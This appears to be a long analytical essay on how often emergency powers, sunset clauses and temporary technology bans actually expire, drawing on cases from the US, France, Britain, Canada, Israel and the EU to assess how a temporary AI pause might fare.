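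Courts have been readier to limit what presidents can do under an emergency than to end the emergency itself. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the main sanctions statute does not authorise tariffs, and Trump withdrew tariffs he had imposed under several emergencies. A month later he renewed the emergency over the trade deficit.

### France and Britain make it ordinary law

France seems to have had a better safeguard. A 1955 law, written for the Algerian war, lets the government declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which only parliament can extend it, for a fixed period. The emergency declared in November 2015 would therefore lapse unless parliament acted. While it lasted, prefects (the state's local representatives) could order house searches at any hour and confine suspects to their homes without asking a judge. Police carried out more than 4,000 of these searches,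 most in the first few months.

On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said he would let France's state of emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, parliament extended the state of emergency by six months. It had not prevented the attack, but after Nice hardly any politician wanted to be the one to lift it.

Emmanuel Macron's government was able to end the emergency in 2017 by moving four of the powers into ordinary counter-terrorism law. These let officials set up security perimeters, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. Parliament softened some of them, for instance by requiring a judge to approve searches and by letting officials confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. It also had enough doubts to make all four expire at the end of 2020, but then extended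 them by seven months because the pandemic had disrupted its work, and made them permanent in July 2021. By then, three years of reports had given legislators a rough idea of how officials used the powers.

Britain took much longer to make its temporary terrorism powers permanent. In November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. Police could hold a suspect for 48 hours, and the home secretary could add five days. He could also exclude people from Great Britain, often by sending them back to Northern Ireland. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the act, called its powers draconian.

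The act would lapse after six months unless both houses of Parliament renewed it. They always did, and they passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Labour Party began voting against renewal in the 1980s, when it was in opposition and could not win. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1988 that four days and six hours was too long to hold a suspect without bringing him before a judge. In response, the government formally opted out of that obligation. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that the act would still be law nearly two decades later.

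The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, first passed in 1974, even though the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely ended the conflict that justified the original. The new act had no expiry date, and its wider definition of terrorism covered religious and foreign causes. Supporters argued that it was more honest to pass a permanent law after proper debate than to renew a temporary one every year. The new act dropped exclusion orders and gave judges the decision on longer detention. But it is hard to count the temporary powers as having ended, since they lasted 26 years and were then replaced by a permanent law.

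Egypt's emergency law let the authorities detain people without charge and try civilians in special courts. It was in force from the 1967 war onward, except for about 18 months before Islamists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981. Each extension had an end date and needed parliament's approval, but the ruling party controlled parliament. The emergency lapsed only in May 2012, after an uprising had removed President Hosni Mubarak. A new constitution in 2014 limited each emergency to three months and a single extension. From 2017 until October 2021, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi got around this limit by letting each emergency expire and then declaring a new one.

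### Identity cards and nine days in Canada

Britain's wartime identity cards ended even though the law kept them in place by default. The National Registration Act of 1939, which made every civilian register and carry a card, was to remain in force until the government formally declared the emergency over. Officials had introduced the cards for conscription, security and rationing, but by 1950 about 39 government agencies were using the records, and police routinely asked for cards.

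In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding in north London and asked to see his identity card. Willcock refused, saying he was a Liberal and against that sort of thing. He lost in court and on appeal because the act was still in force. But the judges did not punish him, and Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, warned that demanding cards from law-abiding people made them resent the police. A public campaign against the cards followed. The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 and abolished the cards in February 1952, expecting to save about £500,000 a year. The registration numbers remained in use as the basis of National Health Service numbers.

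Canada's emergency declaration of February 2022 lasted nine days. Protesters against Covid-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa with lorries for over two weeks and blocked border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988. Police could clear the streets and compel towing companies to help, and banks could freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The declaration would have expired after 30 days, and a vote in either house could have ended it sooner.

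Canada's House of Commons confirmed Justin Trudeau's emergency declaration by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February 2022. He revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating it and several senators openly opposed it. Police had already cleared Ottawa, so he had little to gain from keeping the powers and risked an embarrassing defeat in the Senate. A federal judge ruled the declaration unjustified in January 2024, almost two years later. One rule outlasted the emergency, a requirement that crowdfunding sites report suspicious payments, which the government made permanent in spring 2022.

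Whether a power expires by default does not predict very well whether it lasts. The French and British terrorism laws became permanent even though they would have lapsed if nobody had acted, while the identity cards ended even though they would have continued. The outcome may depend more on whom the power inconvenienced. Nearly every adult in Britain had to carry a card, whereas police used the 1974 act mostly on Irish people, a minority with few votes, and released most of them without charge. French prefects mainly searched the homes of Muslims, and American sanctions fall on foreigners, who cannot vote. This is only a guess from a few cases, and Canada fits it imperfectly, because the account freezes affected few people and still caused an outcry.

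An AI pause would be hard to place on this scale because it would strongly affect a few rich companies, while most people would hardly notice it.

### How the Covid-19 emergencies ended

The pandemic provides a far larger sample, and most governments gave these powers back. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19, according to *This time is different?*, a study of the first wave. Later totals depend on the definition. Page and DeBlock (2023) cite a tracker's count of 112 countries in an emergency or a similar legal state, while International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022) put the share at 59% of 166 countries.

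Some of these emergencies ended early. Japan declared its first on 7 April 2020, in seven prefectures, and soon extended it to the whole country. It was due to run to the end of May, but the government lifted it in stages, finishing on 25 May, according to *Lessons Learned from Japan's Response to the First Wave of COVID-19*. The government gave up little by ending it, because the emergency relied on requests and gave the government no power to keep people indoors. Japan declared further emergencies in 2021 when infections rose, and ended those too.

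Spain required more frequent votes on its emergency powers. *Global Political Logics and Mainstream Discourses on Illness* explains that the state of alarm, Spain's mildest form of emergency, lasts at most 15 days before the government must seek an extension. No deputy voted against the first extension in March 2020, but 155 voted against the sixth in June, and the government let the emergency end that month. When infections returned in the autumn, the government avoided the fortnightly votes by obtaining a single six-month extension. Spain's Constitutional Court later ruled against both the spring lockdown and the six-month extension, in each case after the measure had ended.

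The Network for Public Health Law's *State Emergency Declarations* (2023) shows that all 50 American states had rescinded their COVID-19 emergency declarations by May 2023. In January 2023 Biden announced that the federal emergencies would end on 11 May. Members of Congress had been asking for this since mid-2021, as Hodge (2023) notes in *Out Like a Lion*. In April Congress passed a resolution that ended the national emergency early, and Biden signed it although he had opposed it. It is the only emergency on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended.

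Almost everybody felt the burden of lockdowns, as they had with rationing. Governments also published counts of infections and deaths, so citizens could see the danger fall, and vaccines gave governments a respectable reason to end the restrictions. Few other emergencies have had all three of these conditions. In a TIME article about 2022, a research director at Freedom House, which rates countries' civil liberties, said the last remnants of the pandemic's effect on those liberties were lifting.

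Hungary was one exception. On 30 March 2020 its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* treated this as an early warning for other democracies. Orbán gave up that power in June but regained similar ones in the autumn. In May 2022, as the Covid emergency was about to end, his government amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country, and declared one over the war in Ukraine. In Asia, many governments adopted overly broad restrictions with no sunset clause, according to *Countering Authoritarianism in Asia During COVID-19*, a review by the civil society law group ICNL.

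An emergency that ends on time can still have been unlawful. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more common among democracies. Surprisingly, countries with a better record on the rule of law were also at higher risk. Part of the explanation may be that governments with strict rules have more rules they can break.

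### Do emergencies damage democracy?

If emergencies weaken the institutions that are supposed to end them, even a short emergency could do lasting harm. Anna Lührmann, then deputy director of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, and the political scientist Bryan Rooney tested whether declared emergencies and democratic decline go together. Their 2019 paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, covers 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. V-Dem asks more than 3,000 experts to rate democracy in their countries, and its ratings showed 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. Lührmann and Rooney combined these with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

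They found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. A second edition, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75%. Both are relative increases. If, for illustration, the normal yearly risk of decline were 2%, a 75% increase would make it 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without democratic decline.

In a summary for a general audience, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney add that 86% of the democratic declines that coincided with a state of emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This figure covers only democracies that were already in serious decline, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in collapse.

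It is much less certain whether emergencies cause the decline. A coup attempt or an insurgency can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and controlling for economic conditions will not fully separate the two effects. Some leaders already intend to take power before they declare an emergency. The summary's main example is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used an emergency after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He might have done much of this by other means. Emergencies also suspend rights, and experts may lower a country's rating partly for that reason.

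Lührmann and Rooney wrote in the first edition that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble and then make the trouble worse, and in the summary that emergencies "coincide" with decline. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a Chicago law review, compared three ways terrorism might harm a democracy and tentatively judged emergency powers less important than the growth of a repressive state apparatus and of populist politics. The statistics give good reason to worry about an emergency under a leader who already dislikes limits, but much less reason to worry about one declared by a careful government facing a flood.

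Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined 850 emergencies and measured how quickly civil liberties and institutional quality returned to their earlier levels. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly, while some others recovered very slowly, if at all. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. Governments usually inherit those constitutional rules, so this result is less open to the objection that a power-hungry leader simply declared an emergency. Countries with such constitutions may still differ in other ways.

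### Why lists of survivors mislead

Most cases cited in this debate are famous because they lasted. Standard examples include Egypt, Iran and Israel, which has been in a state of emergency since 1948. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, describes the renewals of Israel's state of emergency as routine. Hardly anyone cites the emergency that George W. Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which suspended a wage rule for construction workers. He revoked it within two months.

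The Israel Democracy Institute's 2026 study covered five countries chosen because democracy had declined in them, including India and Hungary. Choosing cases by their outcome can be a sensible way to learn how leaders abuse emergency powers, but it cannot show how often they do, since it leaves out the countries where nothing went wrong.

A complete list of the emergencies now in force has a similar fault. Suppose a country declares ten emergencies every year, nine lasting a month and one lasting 20 years. After a few decades, the list on any given day will include about 20 of the long emergencies and, on average, fewer than one of the short ones. Someone reading it would conclude that nearly all emergencies last for decades, although 90% end within a month.

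Following every declaration forward is fairer than starting from a list of notorious cases. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* reports that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. One of its chapters, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), identifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. That category includes improper declarations and abuses during the emergency as well as emergencies that ran past their constitutional limit, so the share that overran must be lower. However, an emergency that a compliant parliament lawfully renews for decades would not count as unlawful.

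American national emergencies declared in the 2000s were more likely to last a decade than earlier ones. According to the Brennan Center's dates, presidents declared 28 emergencies under the 1976 act before 2000, and 11 of them lasted at least ten years. Of the 17 declared from 2000 to 2009, 14 lasted that long. The growing use of long-running sanctions probably explains most of the increase.

Even this method can miss a power that moves from one legal basis to another. About half of the short American emergencies from before 2000 concerned export controls or weapons proliferation. Presidents declared several of them because the export control statute kept expiring, and revoked them when Congress revived the statute or another emergency replaced them. Exporters therefore needed licences almost throughout, even though each declaration was brief.

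## How often does a law with an end date actually end?

Legislatures record every law they pass, so researchers can count how often temporary laws end instead of relying on famous cases, but few have done so. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018). Temporary laws made up 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, and 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Bar-Siman-Tov reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws in his study had expired, although many scholars had assumed that legislatures nearly always renew such laws.

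This is good evidence that laws with end dates often expire, at least in one country, but weaker evidence that the policies end with them. A law counts as expired even if parliament extended it four times first or replaced it with a permanent version. In 2003 the Knesset passed a one-year law that stopped most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residency by marrying Israelis. It renewed the law repeatedly until July 2021, when a vote to extend it tied 59 to 59 and it lapsed. Eight months later the Knesset passed a similar law.

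Many temporary laws are also routine. A law that postpones a tax deadline by a year, for example, has served its purpose by the time it expires, so nobody has a reason to renew it. The figure for all temporary laws therefore probably overstates how often a disputed security power or a ban ends on time.

The closest United States equivalent to the Israeli count covers how often temporary bills pass, rather than how often temporary laws end. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that about 31% contained a time limit. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that 13% of the time-limited bills passed, compared with 5% of the others. On those figures, temporary bills were under a third of the bills proposed but slightly more than half of those enacted.

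Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raises its chance of passing by about 60%. The raw gap in passage rates between temporary and permanent bills is far larger, which suggests that the temporary bills were also easier to pass for other reasons. Their model assumes that a temporary law takes less political effort to enact, so the 60% depends partly on that assumption.

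Between 1976 and 1982, 36 American states put end dates on public agencies by setting up sunset reviews like the one in Texas. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that 12 of them had since stopped the reviews. The reviews took time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, and agencies did not close as legislators had expected.

### Why legislators set end dates

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing: a temporary law lapses and a permanent one stays in force. He argues that this matters because passing any law is so hard. In 1789 the first Congress debated whether its tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. An end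 date gives them the power to block a renewal instead.

Alexander Hamilton hoped that end dates would also improve debate. The US Constitution allows Congress to fund the army for only two years at a time. Hamilton argued that this would make legislators regularly reconsider whether the country needed a standing army, and would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen is less sure, because temporary laws may pass more easily and get less scrutiny at each renewal. A bad policy could then survive more easily as a series of short laws than as one permanent law. Congress has funded an army for more than two centuries, and hardly anyone would consider those renewals a broken promise.

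Gersen thinks end dates are most useful when a danger is new and poorly understood, because legislators can act at once and decide again when they know more. His case study is the American response to the September 2001 attacks, mainly the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Early estimates put insured losses from the attacks at between $30 billion and $60 billion, and the companies that insure other insurers said they would stop covering terrorism. The act committed the government to sharing future losses for three years, but Congress took about fifteen months to pass it, and by then the market had largely recovered.

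Insurers had told Congress that private companies could cover hurricanes and earthquakes but not terrorism, but the industry had spent years asking for federal help with natural disasters too. A second vote three years later should have given legislators time to check such claims. Gersen noticed, however, that if companies expect a law to end, their behaviour under it is a poor guide to how they would behave under a permanent one.

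A two-year AI pause would have the same problem. Laboratories might keep their staff and chips and wait for it to end, so legislators would learn little about the cost of a ten-year pause.

Gersen gave the insurance act a mixed verdict. Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. It lapsed once, for twelve days in January 2015.

Sponsors of a law sometimes hope it will outlast its end date. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 included lower rates for individuals, which were due to expire at the end of 2025. The end dates reduced the bill's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which helped it qualify to pass the Senate by a simple majority. Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent in July 2025. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons, however, expired on schedule after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Gun owners and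 manufacturers wanted the ban to lapse, and they only had to stop Congress from acting. AI companies would be in the same position if a pause had an automatic end date.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. To win over doubters, its sponsors agreed that sixteen of its surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

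That left two powers with an end date. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. The other, Section 215, let the FBI get a secret court order for business records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. A third power, from a 2004 law, had the same expiry date. It allowed surveillance of a "lone wolf", a foreigner suspected of terrorism but not linked to any group. Congress later dealt with all three together.

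| Expiry date | What Congress did about the three powers |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended them twice, to 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | Extended them to the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended them by two months |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them by a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them by three months |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended them by four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them a day later until December 2019 |
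| 15 December 2019 | Extended them by three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, the deadline gave its critics bargaining power and helped them change how the government could use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked a last-minute extension, and the three powers lapsed. The law that restored them the next day also ended the bulk collection.

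The second lapse was closer to an accident. In the spring of 2020 the House and the Senate passed different versions of a bill to renew the powers. President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. The lapse was only partial, because investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

Fourteen of the seventeen powers became permanent within five years, and the other three lapsed in 2020 after nine extensions. Officials acknowledged in 2019 that they had never used one of those three, the lone wolf power, but Congress had kept renewing it, usually in the same vote as the other two.

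### Section 702 lapses in 2026

A larger surveillance power reached its end date this year. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including what Americans write to them, without individual warrants. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material. Congress had passed long renewals in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with a few short ones in between.

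In April 2026, members of both parties held out for a rule that the FBI must get a warrant before it reads Americans' messages. They won only a ten-day extension. Guariglia (2026) welcomed it as more time to fight in *Keep Pushing*, a post for a digital rights group. A further extension moved the deadline to 12 June. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed.

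Section 702 expired for the first time after Congress failed to extend it. A week before the deadline, seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat an extension in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June, a short extension failed in the House, and members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

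The collection continued because a special court approves it a year at a time, and each approval remains valid even if the law behind it lapses. Companies still have to hand over messages until 17 March 2027. Some members of Congress worried that companies would challenge the orders in court, though people on all sides expected the challenges to fail. Because little changed on the day, Congress was under less pressure to act quickly.

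If regulators issued fixed-term orders under an AI pause, those orders might still bind a laboratory for months after the pause expired.

By late November Congress had still not renewed Section 702. Democrats had just won both houses in the midterm elections, and some supporters of the power, including senior Democrats, wanted to renew it before the new members arrived. One Republican senator planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said Congress would pass a very different version if it waited until the new year. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*,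 that he had never felt so close to real reform.

### Canada and Britain

The standard example of a sunset clause that worked is the one on two Canadian anti-terrorism powers, which lapsed in 2007 after a vote of 159 to 124. One let a judge compel a person to answer questions about a terrorist offence, and the other let the police arrest someone to prevent an attack.

In five years the police had made no preventive arrests. Prosecutors had obtained one order for a hearing, about the 1985 Air India bombing, but the hearing never took place. Ministers therefore could not point to a plot that either power had stopped. The government also lacked a majority in the Commons. That probably mattered more than the powers' lack of use, since the United States kept renewing its lone wolf power even though it had not been used.

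Canada's Conservatives won a majority in 2011, and in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the Commons voted to restore compulsory hearings and preventive arrest with a five-year limit. In 2019, under a Liberal government, Parliament abolished the hearings but kept preventive arrest.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 passed through Parliament in a few days. It had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. MPs kept them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. They approved the third renewal, in October 2021, without a formal vote. MPs could only accept or reject the remaining powers as a package.

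The six-monthly votes never ended any of the powers. Ministers dropped some early, and most of the rest expired at the two-year limit in March 2022. The government extended a few by six months, including some rules on remote court hearings, and Parliament passed a permanent law on video links in courts.

However, ministers ordered most of England's lockdowns under a public health act of 1984 rather than this act. The 1984 act has no end date, so they could use it again. An end date on an AI pause would likewise achieve little if officials could impose the same limits under a permanent law, such as one on export controls.

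### Does an end date win over opponents?

Politicians often offer an end date to get a disputed law passed. Underhill and Ayres tested whether this works on ordinary people. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through an online work site and showed each one an invented bill. The bill dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor or disabled people, and came in a liberal, neutral or conservative version. The liberal overdose bill would create places where people could use drugs legally with medical help nearby, while the conservative one would increase the penalties for possession.

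A third of the participants read a bill with no end date. Another third read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read that it would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. This last version is a relaxation condition in reverse, since the official's certificate keeps the law alive. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7, and these are the averages:

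| Who read which bill | No end date | Expires unless renewed | Expires unless certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Across all participants, an end date made almost no difference to opinions of a bill. But liberals disliked conservative bills less when the bills had an end date, while conservatives disliked liberal bills just as much with one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side softened its opposition.

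The contrast between left and right may not hold up. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, most groups in the table had fewer than 100 people, and they did not correct for running many statistical tests. The bills' two aims also appealed more to liberals, which may have made them more willing to try a method they disliked. Even the liberals who softened still opposed the bill on average, scoring below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

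Conservatives were also more likely than liberals to think that Congress would keep a law with an end date even if research showed the law had failed. Those who believed this had a good reason to ignore the end date, and the history of the PATRIOT Act partly supports their view.

It matters to a bill's opponents how much an end date helps it pass. Suppose a permanent bill has a 5% chance of passing, an end date raises this by Fagan and Bilgel's 60%, to 8%, and legislators never repeal the permanent law. If they would renew the temporary law indefinitely in five cases out of eight, the chance of a lasting law is 5% either way. If they would renew it more often, the end date makes a lasting law more likely. Opponents of an AI pause who demand an end date as a condition of their support are betting that the renewal rate is lower.

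In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue that legislators should not use temporary laws merely to overcome opposition. Politicians are unlikely to give up such a convenient way to compromise. Bar-Siman-Tov says in Shomrim's *The political turmoil* that even Israeli governments that cannot agree among themselves sometimes settle on a temporary law.

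### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a legislature votes every year on whether to extend an AI pause, and each extension passes with probability r, regardless of earlier votes. The chance of ten extensions in a row is r to the tenth power, which is about 35% if r is 0.9 and about 82% if r is 0.98.

The average number of votes up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.9, that gives 10 votes and a pause of roughly a decade; if r is 0.98, it gives 50 votes and a pause of roughly half a century. Nobody could tell these two values of r apart by watching a handful of votes. For the pause to have an even chance of ending within ten years, r would have to be about 0.93.

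Real votes are not independent, partly because some laws are more popular than others. Imagine 100 temporary laws, of which 50 are certain to win every renewal and 50 have an 80% chance of winning each one. The average success rate in the first year is 90%, so the simple formula predicts that about 35 laws will survive ten votes. About 55 will, including all 50 popular ones. Over the same period, the renewal rate climbs from 90% to 98% as the less popular ones expire. An observer might conclude that legislators had stopped paying attention, although no single law had become easier to renew.

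The same circumstances can also affect several renewal votes. A party may hold its majority through successive renewals and then lose it, as Himes feared when he urged Congress to act before January. A terrorist attack can make the next few renewals almost certain, and a scandal can put them all at risk. For an AI pause, one serious accident might secure several years of renewals, while news that a rival country was breaking the pause might prevent the next one.

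Legislators who have voted for a measure four times may find it awkward to oppose it the fifth time. But legislators sometimes win changes when a measure is renewed, as they did in 2015, and those changes can make the next vote easier or harder.

The formula also counts a law as ended at the first failed vote, but legislators often restore laws that have lapsed. They restored the PATRIOT Act powers after a day in 2015, the terrorism insurance programme after twelve days, Israel's marriage law after eight months and Canada's police powers after six years. A laboratory that restarted a large training run the day after a pause lapsed would face a real risk that legislators would restore the ban before the run finished.

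## What became of earlier temporary bans on technologies?

Earlier moratoria on technologies are a closer match for an AI pause than surveillance and terrorism laws are, because a pause would mainly restrain laboratories and companies. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett divided such moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that governments later wrote into law as indefinite bans. He argued that governments might well extend an AI pause.

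Barnett put three moratoria in the quick group. In 1974 biologists halted some recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous or easier to catch. In 2013 a regulator told a company to stop selling genetic health tests, but allowed some again from 2015. His indefinite group contained the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the bans on human cloning and on germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants inherit.

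The nuclear example belongs in neither group. Barnett presented the 1958 moratorium as one that the treaty of 1963 made permanent, but the Soviet Union and the United States had both gone back to testing in 1961. It collapsed before the negotiators had agreed on anything, which is the failure that people who want an AI pause fear most. Other cases blur the line as well, since some bans ended and came back, and one outlived the law that created it. These are ten cases, half of them Barnett's:

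| Ban | Original promise | If nobody acted | Who could end it | How long it lasted | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists understood or could contain the hazards | Continued | Biologists | 7 months | Over; safety rules remain |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until a new review policy | Continued | US government | 3 years | Over, but a second pause began in 2025 |
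| EU approvals of genetically modified crops, 1998 | Until new labelling rules | Continued | EU governments and the European Commission | 5½ years | Imports legal; farmers grow very little |
| US offshore drilling leases, 1981 | One budget year at a time | Lapsed | Congress | 27 years | Over |
| US and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, during talks | Lapsed | Either government | Nearly 3 years | Collapsed in 1961 |
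| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Zero catches, with a review by 1990 | Continues | Three-quarters of voting members | 40 years | In force |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Until a solution for nuclear waste | Continues | State legislature, or state officials once the condition holds | 50 years | In force |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | Limited testing could resume | President and Congress | 34 years | Still observed |
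| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Three months | Lapsed | German government | 3 months, then a permanent law | No reactors left |
| Human germline editing, 2015 | Until safe and widely accepted | Continues in most countries | National governments | 11 years | In force |

### Three bans that ended once new rules were ready

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or put DNA from animal viruses into them. The group feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with the riskier experiments confined to more secure laboratories.

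Most of the people who made this decision wanted to get back to work, and they could meet their own condition by agreeing on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to loosen them within about three years, as the accidents people had feared did not happen. Although the ban was one of the quickest on record to end, the committee that NIH had set up in 1974 to oversee the field reviewed gene therapy trials for decades, and NIH gave it a different role only in 2019.

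The gain-of-function pause took longer to end. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until officials wrote a policy for reviewing such work, which they finished in December 2017. Commercial pressure can't have ended the pause, because hardly any company wanted to do the experiments.

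In May 2025, after years of argument over whether the Covid-19 virus had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a second pause until officials had a stricter policy. His order gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline. Barnett wrote before this happened, and his example now looks more like a ban that comes and goes with public fear than one that ended.

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though no European law required them to. The following June, five of them, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The new rules took effect in April 2004, but ministers still couldn't agree on the first application, for a type of sweetcorn. Under EU procedure,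 their deadlock passed the decision to the European Commission, which approved the sweetcorn in May. If a deadlock had counted as a refusal, the halt might have continued for years.

The sweetcorn approval covered imports only. European farmers still grow just one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt began, and most of it grows in Spain. Since 2015 EU governments have been free to forbid cultivation, and more than half of them did so. The end of the moratorium therefore affected trade much more than farming. In Switzerland, outside the EU, voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing such crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it each time it was due to expire.

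### Drilling and the price of petrol

From 1981 the US Congress added a clause to each year's budget law that stopped the Interior Department from selling drilling leases in certain waters. The clause first covered part of the Californian coast, and later most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. From 1990 presidents added a separate ban. Congress could have ended its ban in any year by leaving out the clause, but it renewed the ban for more than 25 years.

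By the summer of 2008 petrol cost over $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban on offshore drilling in July, and the Democratic-controlled Congress let its own expire at the end of September. In 2005 it would have been reasonable to call this moratorium permanent, and some bans that look permanent today may also end.

Little drilling followed in the reopened waters. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 made new leases unpopular, and later presidents closed many areas again. The last lease sale off California was in 1984, although the Trump administration proposed new ones in November 2025. The 2010 spill also led to a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The government lifted the ban seven weeks early, but companies waited another four months, until late February 2011, for the first permit for the kind of well it had covered.

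### Two nuclear test moratoria

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing was an exchange of promises. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) repeated his August offer to suspend American tests for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union tested. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested again within days. Eisenhower could have ended the moratorium then, but he kept to it, and the Soviet tests stopped.

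After an extension, the American promise not to test expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to test again and promised only to announce any test in advance. Neither side tested for the next 20 months, though neither had a firm promise from the other. Meanwhile, the negotiators argued over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors on its territory might discover how much it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it had.

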